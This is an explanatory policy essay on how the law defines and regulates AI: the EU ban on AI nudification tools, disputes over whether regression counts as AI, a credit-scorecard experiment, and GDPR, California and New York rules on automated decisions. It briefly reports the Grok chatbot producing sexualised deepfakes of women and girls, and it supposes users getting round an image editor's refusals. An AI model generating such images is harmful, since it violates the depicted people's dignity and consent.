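The European Union dealt with these tools by banning a use of AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. The table breaks its wording into elements.

| Element | Wording | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" | Both makers and professional users can break the law |
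| Software | "an AI system that generates or manipulates" | A person editing by hand in ordinary software is outside the ban |
| Output | "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | Cartoons are outside the ban |
| Subject | "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities" | Invented people are outside the ban |
| Consent | Made without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to "that generation or manipulation" | Permission to publish a holiday photograph is not enough |

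A second point, (bb), bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The ban applies regardless of consent, but it exempts conduct that national law permits, such as police investigations or tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

Further paragraphs limit who is liable. Making a system available is illegal if the system is intended to produce such material. It is also illegal if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without major technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The amending regulation's recitals state that developers may still build the technical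 capability.

Suppose two companies sell products that run on the same image model. One offers a general picture editor that refuses requests to undress people, and fixes it whenever someone reports a way around the refusals. The other advertises an app for undressing classmates. Only the first product is legal, although the model is equally large, general and capable in both. If the owner of a gossip website gets past the first company's safeguards to make fake nudes of an actor for the site, the owner breaks the ban. A customer who does the same to a colleague for private reasons does not, though national criminal law may apply.

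A model's generality would have been a poor guide to whether it would produce sexualised deepfakes. The best-known scandal involved Grok, a general chatbot, which produced large numbers of them depicting women and girls after it gained picture editing in late December 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) calls this an opportunity to test the EU's existing laws, and investigations into the social network X began soon afterwards. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead members on the amendments, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law", according to Euronews (2026). A rule about intended or foreseeable use applies to both Grok and a small app.

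The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cites research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The first day is too early to judge how well the ban will work, but the fines may not deter operators whom European authorities cannot find or reach.

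### Checks at other points

People who want AI law to cover only the most capable models can reply to these examples that narrow tools are easier to control elsewhere. In biology, for instance, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the design came from a large model, a small one or a textbook, so nobody has to define AI, and researchers remain free to use design tools as they like.

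Screening also has gaps. A 2024 US framework made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, which left out buyers without such money, and in May 2025 another executive order told officials to revise or replace it. Screening also has to keep up with AI design tools. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that the screening software then in use had weaknesses against AI-designed proteins, and its suppliers improved it. If screening were compulsory and well maintained, it would probably do more good than a compute threshold for biological models, because it controls a physical step that is much harder to copy than a model file.

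Fake nudes have no such step, because the image itself is harmful. The United States relies mainly on criminal law and a duty on platforms. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, people who publish such images face up to two years in prison, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a complaint, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The act covers fakes made with any software, so it also applies to the hand-edited pictures the EU ban leaves out. US authorities used it in 2026 to seize sites that posted deepfakes. On one of them, CFake.com, French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people.

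These measures act mostly after someone has published an image. The EU ban applies earlier, when a company offers the tool, and can apply even if the user keeps the image private. The businesses that nudifying sites depend on are another possible target. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since 10 September 2025, that five of the top ten sites used the internet company Cloudflare, and that six let people log in through Google. NewsIreland.EU reports that the European Commission has sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of these tools.

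The underlying models are harder to control. AI Forensics, a non-profit, audited small web applications called Spaces on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that only 3% moderated their output and that, according to the lead researcher, most of those tested could produce non-consensual intimate images. A Space that accepts uploaded photographs is arguably an AI system that someone has put into service, so the EU ban could apply to its publisher. Under the Act, model files with no interface are not an AI system by themselves. Someone who downloads them and makes fake nudes for private reasons falls outside the ban on use, so the victim would have to rely on other law, such as criminal law.

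The alternative controls weaken the case for special rules only for frontier models, because most of them are special rules too. Congress had to pass the Take It Down Act, the EU had to amend Article 5, and governments would have to make DNA screening compulsory. Each measure targets one harm and has the advantage of not needing a general definition of a dangerous model. But each was, or would be, adopted after someone had noticed that harm. A law that covers only the most capable models would not help governments notice a new harm from a small tool that nobody has to register, test or report.

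## Whether AI can be told apart from rules and ordinary statistics

A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can check whether a model exceeds it. The narrow view of the EU definition depends on a line between AI and ordinary software, which nobody has quantified. The European Commission tried to mark that line with examples in its guidelines, which describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even if they can infer "in a narrow manner".

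| Excluded group | One of the Commission's examples | Reason for the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up part of a weather simulation | It improves the speed of a calculation and does not adjust a decision-making model |
| Basic data processing | A database search for customers who bought a product last month | It involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
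| Classical heuristics | A chess program with a hand-written scoring formula | It applies predefined rules instead of learning from data |
| Simple prediction | A forecast of a shop's daily sales from an average | A basic statistical rule could perform as well |

The Commission excludes basic data processing and classical heuristics because of how people built them. It excludes the optimisation software because of what the machine learning is used for, and simple prediction because of how well the software performs. Two systems that work alike can therefore be classified differently. The Commission's examples of software outside the definition include a trained model that predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate bandwidth. Its examples of AI include a trained model that predicts energy use from smart meters and weather forecasts.

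Performance is an awkward ground for excluding a system from the Act. Applying the test requires building a basic rule and comparing it with the system on the same data. The test can also exempt software that works badly. A bank's trained loan scorer would fall outside the Act if it predicted no better than a simple average, much as Schuett's self-driving car would escape a definition that required success.

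The Commission also treats long use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Data Protection Report suggests this is because the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. But some standard machine learning methods are also old. Researchers published the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by looking at the most similar old ones, in 1967, and decision trees were well known by the mid-1980s. Years of use are reassuring only if somebody checked the results during that time, which the Post Office did not do properly with Horizon.

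### Expert systems and rules written by people

An early medical expert system combined rules supplied by doctors with a separate program, called an inference engine, that chained the rules together. If one rule led from A to B and another from B to C, the engine could get from A to C although nobody had written that rule. The Commission counts these systems as AI, but recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", wording that fits the doctors' rules.

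The two positions are compatible if the test is whether people or the engine drew the conclusions, since people wrote the rules but the engine combined them. With thousands of rules, some of the combinations will surprise the doctors, which is a decent reason to treat the system like learned software. But a programmer can often write the same rules as a long series of ordinary "if" statements and get the same answer for every patient. Only the version with the engine would clearly be AI, so a benefits office's choice between the two designs would also determine its legal duties.

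The Commission applies this distinction inconsistently. It lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations through which knowledge-based AI systems reason, yet it excludes a database that sorts and a chess program that searches from its definition of AI. It names expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

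The lawyers at Data Protection Report conclude that the Commission seems to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them. That test could work if the Commission had said how complex the rules must be. But the Commission also excludes a kind of chess computer that the same lawyers call "ground-breaking and highly complex", so complexity can't fully explain what it excludes.

### Three readings of the passage on regression

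The dispute with the most money at stake is over one sentence in paragraph 42 of the guidelines. The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", in which it includes linear and logistic regression. It adds that these models have "the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing.

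Banks and insurers would like this to mean that regression is not AI. Data Protection Report called the passage potentially "hugely impactful", because lenders commonly use regression to score borrowers and insurers use it to underwrite life and health policies. Both uses are on the Act's high-risk list, but on this reading many of the systems that the list seems to describe would fall outside the Act.

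In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (September 2026), Villalobos-Quesada offers a second, much narrower reading, in which the Commission probably meant to exclude software that speeds up the fitting of a regression, not the regression itself.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the human rights organisation Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), reaches a similar result using a later paragraph, in which the Commission contrasts software that only computes more efficiently with software that adjusts its "decision making models". According to ICCL, a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance is the second kind, so the Act covers it.

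The narrower readings fit the guidelines better. The Commission's examples in this group are physics simulations and satellite bandwidth, and neither involves predicting anything about a person. Regression is also a type of model, not an optimisation method. People use an optimisation method to set its parameters, as they do when training a neural network.

The sentence about the capacity to infer is harder to defend on any reading. Recital 12 states that this capacity "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". If so, a model that has the capacity does more than basic data processing. ICCL adds that the recital joins the three activities with "or", so any one of them is enough, and a regression is a form of modelling. The recital is part of the legislation and the guidelines are not binding, so a court that noticed the conflict would have good reason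 to follow the recital.

Industry has one argument from the drafting history for excluding logistic regression, but it is weak. The Council's 2022 text named logistic regression as a machine learning technique, and the final Act does not. However, the recital in the final Act names no individual methods.

### Five levels of inference

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system can infer with a scale from 0 to 4. The scale measures how much the data, rather than the developers, determine how a system turns inputs into outputs.

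| Level | What the data determine | Example | Is it AI, according to Poretschkin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people fixed | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options the system uses | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
| 3a | Rules or branches that people can read | Decision trees | Yes |
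| 3b | Relations of similarity between cases | Nearest-neighbour methods | Yes |
| 4 | The features themselves | Deep neural networks | Yes |

The scale does not show which levels the law counts as AI. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 is not AI and level 2 is in doubt. If estimating a few numbers from data counts as deriving a model, as the wording of recital 12 allows, AI starts at level 1. Poretschkin considers both readings possible. The scale covers only systems built from data, so it does not help with expert systems.

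Mathematically there is no natural gap at level 1. A logistic regression estimates the probability of an event as

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are facts about a person and the computer estimates b and the w's from past cases. If you take out all the facts and leave only b, the formula gives everyone the average rate, which the Commission would class as simple prediction. Add income, then past debts, and it becomes a credit model. Put layers of further calculation between the facts and the final formula, and it becomes a neural network. Each of these steps is small.

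The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also blurred. Suppose software divides a scale from 0 to 100 into bands, cutting only at whole numbers. A single cut can go in 99 places, so the software is selecting from a short list, which is level 2. Five cuts can be placed in more than 71 million combinations, which no person has reviewed in advance, so it makes more sense to say that the software constructed the bands from the data. Poretschkin accepts that with only one or two cuts the system would not reach level 3.

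A legal line may still be possible. Speed limits also divide a continuous scale and work in practice, but a speed limit is a number that drivers can look up. Statisticians do have a numerical measure of how much freedom a type of model has to fit different patterns, called the VC dimension, but Poretschkin left it out of the scale because it can be complicated to calculate.

### Two credit scorecards from the same records

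Poretschkin and Naeven then built two credit scorecards to see whether they would count as AI. A scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for income, past late payments and so on, and a higher total means a lower risk. The researchers used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers that records whether each one went more than 90 days overdue on a debt. They left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, built both scorecards on 70% of the records and kept 30% for testing.

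Both scorecards followed the same basic steps:

1. Divide each variable, such as monthly income, into bands.
2. Give each band a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of its share of good borrowers divided by its share of defaulters.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these weights.
4. Convert the result into points, so that 20 more points double the odds that the borrower will not default.

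For example, when the researchers split incomes into equal-sized bands, the lowest band contained 13.1% of the good borrowers and 17.6% of the defaulters. Its weight of evidence is ln(0.131 / 0.176), or about −0.30. A negative value means higher risk.

The scorecards differed in who chose the bands, and for one of them a decision-tree algorithm did. The algorithm makes the cut that most lowers average entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, and then repeats the process on each part. A group in which a share p of borrowers defaulted has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 if all or none of them defaulted and 1 if exactly half did. The researchers only set limits, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in each band. Software also chose the variables, adding whichever one improved the predictions most until the gain became too small. This scorecard is at level 3a because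 an algorithm chose its bands.

For the other scorecard, the researchers picked the variables and set the bands by hand, checking tables of default rates and moving the cuts until the bands separated good borrowers from bad ones well. The computer only estimated the regression coefficients, so the scorecard stayed at level 1.

One of the two measures used to compare the scorecards was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not default. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The data-driven scorecard reached 0.8517 and the hand-binned one 0.8502, a difference of 15 pairs in 10,000. The test data contained roughly 3,000 defaulters, so the sampling error on either figure alone is about 0.004. The difference between them is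 measured more precisely than that because both scorecards ranked the same people.

The gap is slightly wider in average precision, which measures how many of the people a scorecard marks as riskiest actually default. Poretschkin considers it more robust than AUROC when defaults are rare, as they are here. The data-driven scorecard scored 0.3737 and the hand-binned one 0.3602, so letting the data choose the bands helped only a little. A random ranking would score about 0.07, since about 7% of borrowers defaulted.

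The points are also very close for many applicants. The table's example is someone who has a monthly income of 4,500, has paid 30 to 59 days late once and never later, and uses 5% of their available credit.

| Item | Data-driven bands | Hand-made bands |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −3 | −2 |
| One payment 30–59 days late | −13 | −14 |
| No payments 60–89 days late | 3 | 3 |
| No payments 90 or more days late | 6 | 6 |
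| 5% of available credit in use | 27 | 26 |
| Total for these items | 20 | 19 |

Two tools can be equally accurate overall and still refuse different people. An applicant using 12% of their credit gets 23 points for that item on one scorecard and 16 on the other. Each point changes the odds by about 3.5%, so the seven-point difference changes them by about 27%, which could decide a borderline case.

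### What follows for a listed high-risk use

Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, a bank with the data-driven scorecard will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, while a bank with the hand-binned one will not. Only an applicant refused by the first bank could ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people that right when high-risk AI systems contribute to certain decisions. An applicant refused by the second bank could not tell from the two tables of points why the law treated them differently.

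A bank could also easily move a scorecard from one side of the line to the other. Poretschkin distinguishes between adjusting the algorithm's bands and replacing them. The income bands from 3,332.5 to 3,920.5 and from 3,920.5 to 4,621.5 carry the same number of points, so an expert would probably merge them, and the scorecard would remain at level 3a. If the expert instead discards the algorithm's cuts and sets new ones, the scorecard loses the capacity to infer that came from the bands. Because the component with the highest level determines the level of the whole system, the bank would have to do this for every variable and also choose the variables by hand. That might take an analyst a few weeks. If the loss of accuracy is as small as in this experiment, many banks would find the work cheaper than compliance.

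The hand-made bands also depended on the data. The person who drew them looked at default rates for the same borrowers and tried to improve a statistical measure, roughly as the algorithm did. Under the exclusion, the legal difference would depend on whether a person or a program searched for the bands.

Under the Commission's test for simple prediction, if a regression on hand-made bands counts as a basic statistical rule, the data-driven scorecard might also fall outside the definition, because the hand-made one performs nearly as well. The same would be true of an expensive neural network that did no better than a regression. These odd results are a reason to think the Commission had only averages and similar baselines in mind, which are the examples it gives.

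Lawyers at Linklaters doubt that the grey area matters much in practice. They think the technology needed for the heavily regulated uses "will often clearly be an 'AI system'", and that the question is largely academic for other uses. Credit scoring is a counterexample. Legislators listed it as a heavily regulated use, but classical scorecards typically use logistic regression, whose status as AI is uncertain. Poretschkin describes these scorecards as widely deployed and accepted by regulators, particularly in consumer lending.

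The dispute is less pressing for now because systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are exempt, as the Commission notes in a footnote to paragraph 42. A bank that introduces a regression scorecard before December 2027 can therefore postpone the question until it significantly redesigns the scorecard. The dispute will matter most for new entrants and for banks that rebuild their scorecards after that date.

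### A questionnaire for rheumatic diseases

Villalobos-Quesada, of Leiden University Medical Centre, tested the definition on a medical tool instead. SPIDeRR is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that someone with joint or muscle complaints has one of several rheumatic diseases. It uses their answers to an online questionnaire about symptoms such as morning stiffness and fatigue. Researchers chose the variables for their clinical relevance, and a computer estimated the weight of each from earlier questionnaires. The weights are now fixed, but the tool is not yet in use.

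She turned the seven elements of the EU definition into a list of questions and answered them for SPIDeRR. Four were easy, because the tool runs on a machine, has an objective, produces an output and can influence its surroundings. The same is true of a tax calculator or an appointment scheduler. The tool does not adapt after deployment, but the definition makes adaptiveness optional. The classification therefore depended on autonomy and inference, and for both she got one answer for the development phase and another for the use phase.

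During development, the software estimated the weights by itself from the data, which looks like inference. In use, it runs only when someone completes the form, and then does a fixed sum that a person could work out by hand. Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm conclusion. She thought SPIDeRR might have only a narrow capacity for inference, but it didn't match any of the Commission's examples of excluded systems.

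One argument for leaving SPIDeRR out is that the Act regulates products on the market, so their behaviour in use should carry more weight than how they were developed. She finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that an element may be present in only one phase. The argument would also exempt most commercial machine learning, as would the actuaries' argument about fixed parameters, because the calculation inside a frozen image classifier is just as fixed, though too long to do by hand. Judged by its development, SPIDeRR is at level 1 of the Fraunhofer scale, with variables chosen by people and numbers estimated from data, so the answer again depends on the regression dispute.

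Developers who cannot tell whether the law applies may assume that it does. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her own research group has seen over-cautious interpretations, and that a Dutch non-profit advised organisations to "err on the side of caution". She worries about the burden of treating simple statistics as AI for no clear benefit, and about authorities in different countries giving different answers. The Netherlands, for example, has published its own guidelines. Her evidence for over-caution is anecdotal, but it is plausible that organisations would lean this way, because a hospital risks a fine if it wrongly decides it is outside the Act and only wastes some work if it wrongly decides it is inside.

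The US budget office's rule that no system is "too simple" to be AI avoids this doubt. SPIDeRR and both scorecards would qualify under it, because software estimated some of their numbers from data.

### Tests based on know-how or control

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and legal scholars, proposed replacing the single question about inference with three factors. The idea came from an August 2024 article by the law professor Christiane Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler, who found it almost impossible to separate AI from similar systems using the Act's definition, according to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024). The two then drafted ELI's response to the Commission's consultation, as European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) records.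 The factors are set out in the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025):

- the amount of data or specialist knowledge that went into development
- the extent to which the system creates know-how while it operates
- the degree of "formal indeterminacy" of its outputs

Formal indeterminacy presumably concerns whether a fixed procedure can establish one answer to the task. It can for a tax calculation, but not for a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan. On this reading, the two scorecards would get the same result on all three factors, because both drew on the same records and on expertise in lending, neither learns in use, and both answer a question without a single correct procedure. That is a clear improvement on a test that separates them. Robodebt is harder to place. Its development drew on hardly any data or expertise, but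 it tried to establish what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which could not be worked out from the yearly total.

But the factors are matters of degree, so someone would still have to decide how much of each is enough, and how to treat a system that is high on one and low on the others. Wendehorst and Nessler presented the proposal two weeks after the guidelines came out. They warned that spelling and grammar checkers might count as AI under the Commission's approach. The Commission had not adopted the three factors.

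In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) want to stop defining AI by technical complexity altogether. They argue that fairly simple software can lead to high-risk outcomes, using the example of COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They warn that excluding such software would let companies avoid the law through their choice of technique, especially when a rule-based system contains results that came from statistics or machine learning. The hand-binned scorecard is close to being such a system.

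Meinel and colleagues suggest "limited controllability" as a better sign of an AI system. This would fit the reasons people give for regulating AI, since they mostly worry about software whose makers cannot fully foresee or correct its behaviour. The test would treat the two scorecards alike, but it might exempt both, because anyone can read a table of points and change it. It would therefore draw a more sensible boundary without necessarily covering more of the simple software that has harmed people.

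### No ruling and no revised guidance

When the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, it said they were designed to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025). An official repeated at the ELI event that the Commission would keep refining them. But the version the Commission formally adopted that July kept the sentences on regression, years of use and performance that ICCL had criticised. No later revision appears to have followed, as Villalobos-Quesada's paper of September 2026 still relies on the July 2025 text.

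Data Protection Report advises firms to reverse the Act's order by looking at the use first, and asking whether a tool is an AI system only if the use is prohibited or listed. It says the definition is hardly worth arguing over for possible prohibited practices, because such practices probably raise problems under other laws too.

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the definition, but the cases that have reached it so far, all from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, are poorly suited to the purpose. The first, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), concerned automatically generated phone bills. The Bulgarian court asked seventeen questions, including whether Article 86 entitles a customer to know which algorithm calculated a bill. It did not ask whether billing software is an AI system, although a program that multiplies usage by a tariff would very probably not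 be one.

In July 2025, the same court sent a second request in a dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

A third case comes closer to the definition of AI. A Bulgarian court hearing a dispute between two insurers has asked the Court of Justice whether software used by a court-appointed expert to prepare a report is a high-risk AI system. The software "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and suggests that, read literally, the high-risk entry for courts does not cover an expert's software, because an expert is not a judicial authority. The Court of Justice could therefore answer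 without deciding whether an automated calculation is AI.

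## Whether human involvement justifies an exemption

In the Bulgarian insurance case, an expert signs the report that the software helped produce, and a judge then decides the dispute. Many laws exempt software used this way, whether or not it counts as AI, because a person makes the final decision. The exemption makes sense if that person would usually notice when the software was wrong. Researchers have run experiments to see how often people notice such errors.

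### Four thresholds, from "solely" to "assist"

As worded, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets the threshold that exempts the most software. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. California's 2025 privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring and promotion, covers tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Canada's directive for federal departments covers anything that "assists" an official's judgment, and Colorado's "materially influence" test is nearly as wide.

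Suppose an employer uses a trained model to score 500 job applicants from 0 to 100. The table applies the wording of the four texts to four ways of using the scores, assuming they all bind the employer.

| Use of the score | GDPR Article 22 | California | New York City | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk confirms the rejections without opening the applications | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
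| A trained recruiter reads every application, but the score counts for more than anything else | Arguable | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reads every application, and the score counts for less than experience | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

In California, an employer does not qualify for an exemption by having a clerk sign off on a score. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* defines human involvement as review by someone who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. European data protection authorities take a similar view of Article 22 and disregard token review. But if a recruiter meets California's three conditions, the employer is exempt no matter how much weight the recruiter gives the score.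 California's phrase "substantially replace" therefore exempts at least as much as Article 22's "solely", although it sounds as if it would cover more decisions.

New York's wording also covers less than it seems to. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote rules that limit "substantially assist or replace" to three situations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. If the score counts for 30% of the decision, and experience and interviews for 35% each, the law does not apply. If the score counts for 36% and the others for 32% each, it does, though an applicant could not tell the difference. While the city was drafting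 the rules, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that they were narrower than the City Council had intended.

The EU's AI Act also has a threshold for how much a system influences decisions, separate from the slight independence, called autonomy, that its definition of AI requires. Under Article 6(3), a system for a use on Annex III's list of high-risk uses is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. This could exempt software that only sorts incoming applications into folders. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's characteristics. A loan scorer that meets the Act's definition of AI therefore remains high-risk even if an officer carefully reviews its scores.

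### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how its scoring works, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had not decided anything, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*.

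The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. Under its ruling, quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, automatically producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court accepted the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

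The Court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not then claim an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to give one but, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-Making under the GDPR* describes, generally would not have the information. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it first. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national law gave SCHUFA an exception.

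SCHUFA has long relied largely on logistic regression, whose status under the AI Act is uncertain. That uncertainty did not matter in this case, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data. The harder question is how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply, and the Court gave no figure. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores. Its officers may be copying the score, or they may have read each file and reached the same conclusion because most of those people were bad risks. The refusal rate is the same either way, so it cannot by itself show whether anyone reviewed the files.

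A second ruling, in February 2025, made the classification more useful to the people affected. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

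In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when companies may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The permitted grounds would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent, but a company could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have taken the same decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not directly undo the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment would matter less, however, because more of the scoring that counts as an automated decision would be lawful. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

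### What California's narrowing saved

California's regulator initially proposed a much wider threshold. Its November 2024 version also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision. That version generally excluded spreadsheets, but an example in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* showed that the rules would still apply to an employer that used spreadsheet formulas to determine whom to dismiss.

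Business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected, and in May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace". Its board adopted the final text that July. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. It requires them to tell people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and usually offer a way to opt out. The spreadsheet used to pick employees for dismissal is now exempt if a manager who meets the three conditions reviews its list.

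The agency's staff estimated the savings, but reports of the change give different figures because some figures also cover unrelated rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

| What the estimate covers | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-decision rules, first year | $834 million | $143 million | 83% |
| Whole package, first year | About $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion | 64% |
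| Whole package, ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion | 50% |

The first row comes from LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* and the second from Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The ten-year totals come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the automated-decision rules as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

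Staff also predicted that 90% of the businesses covered by the draft would no longer have to comply. If that figure and the 83% describe the same duties, a tenth of the businesses would bear 17% of the old cost, so the average cost per covered business would rise by about 70%. This is probably because the businesses still covered automate the most.

When the agency changed the threshold, it also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and dropped its rules on behavioural advertising and on using personal data to train these systems. The published totals combine the savings from all these changes, so nobody can tell how much of the $691 million first-year reduction came from exempting tools that people review. The totals also count only savings to businesses and leave out any losses to people whom an exempt tool wrongly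 refused.

The agency justified the change by saying that use "without any human involvement" carries a higher risk. Supporters of stronger rules replied that an employer could escape regulation by claiming that its software was only advisory, LAist reported. EPIC called the new definition "dangerously underinclusive". The three conditions partly address the concern about advisory software, because the employer's claim fails if the reviewer has no authority or looks only at the score. But the employer is the first to judge whether it meets the conditions.

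A comment on the draft, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, went further in defending exemptions. Its example is a law firm that decides to pay a bonus to everyone who works more than a certain number of hours, and uses a program to find those people. According to the comment, the firm has already made the decision and the program only carries it out. This is convincing for the bonus, since the firm chose the rule and hours are easy to count. But Robodebt fits the same description, because officials had chosen the averaging in advance.

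The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted "execute a decision" from its definition only because it thought "replace" already covered the point. It also removed every mention of artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would then describe their algorithms as AI to avoid the rules. The agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that uses computation on personal information to replace human decisions.

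### New York's 391 employers

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, but the law does not forbid tools with poor audit results.

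For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' audit reports and notices in October and November 2023, as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its pages on two job sites, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice, about 5% in each case.

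The study does not establish how many of the 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden an unfavourable audit, or have emailed its notices to applicants, in which case the students could not see them because they did not apply. It may also have decided that the law does not apply because its managers give something else more weight than the score. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

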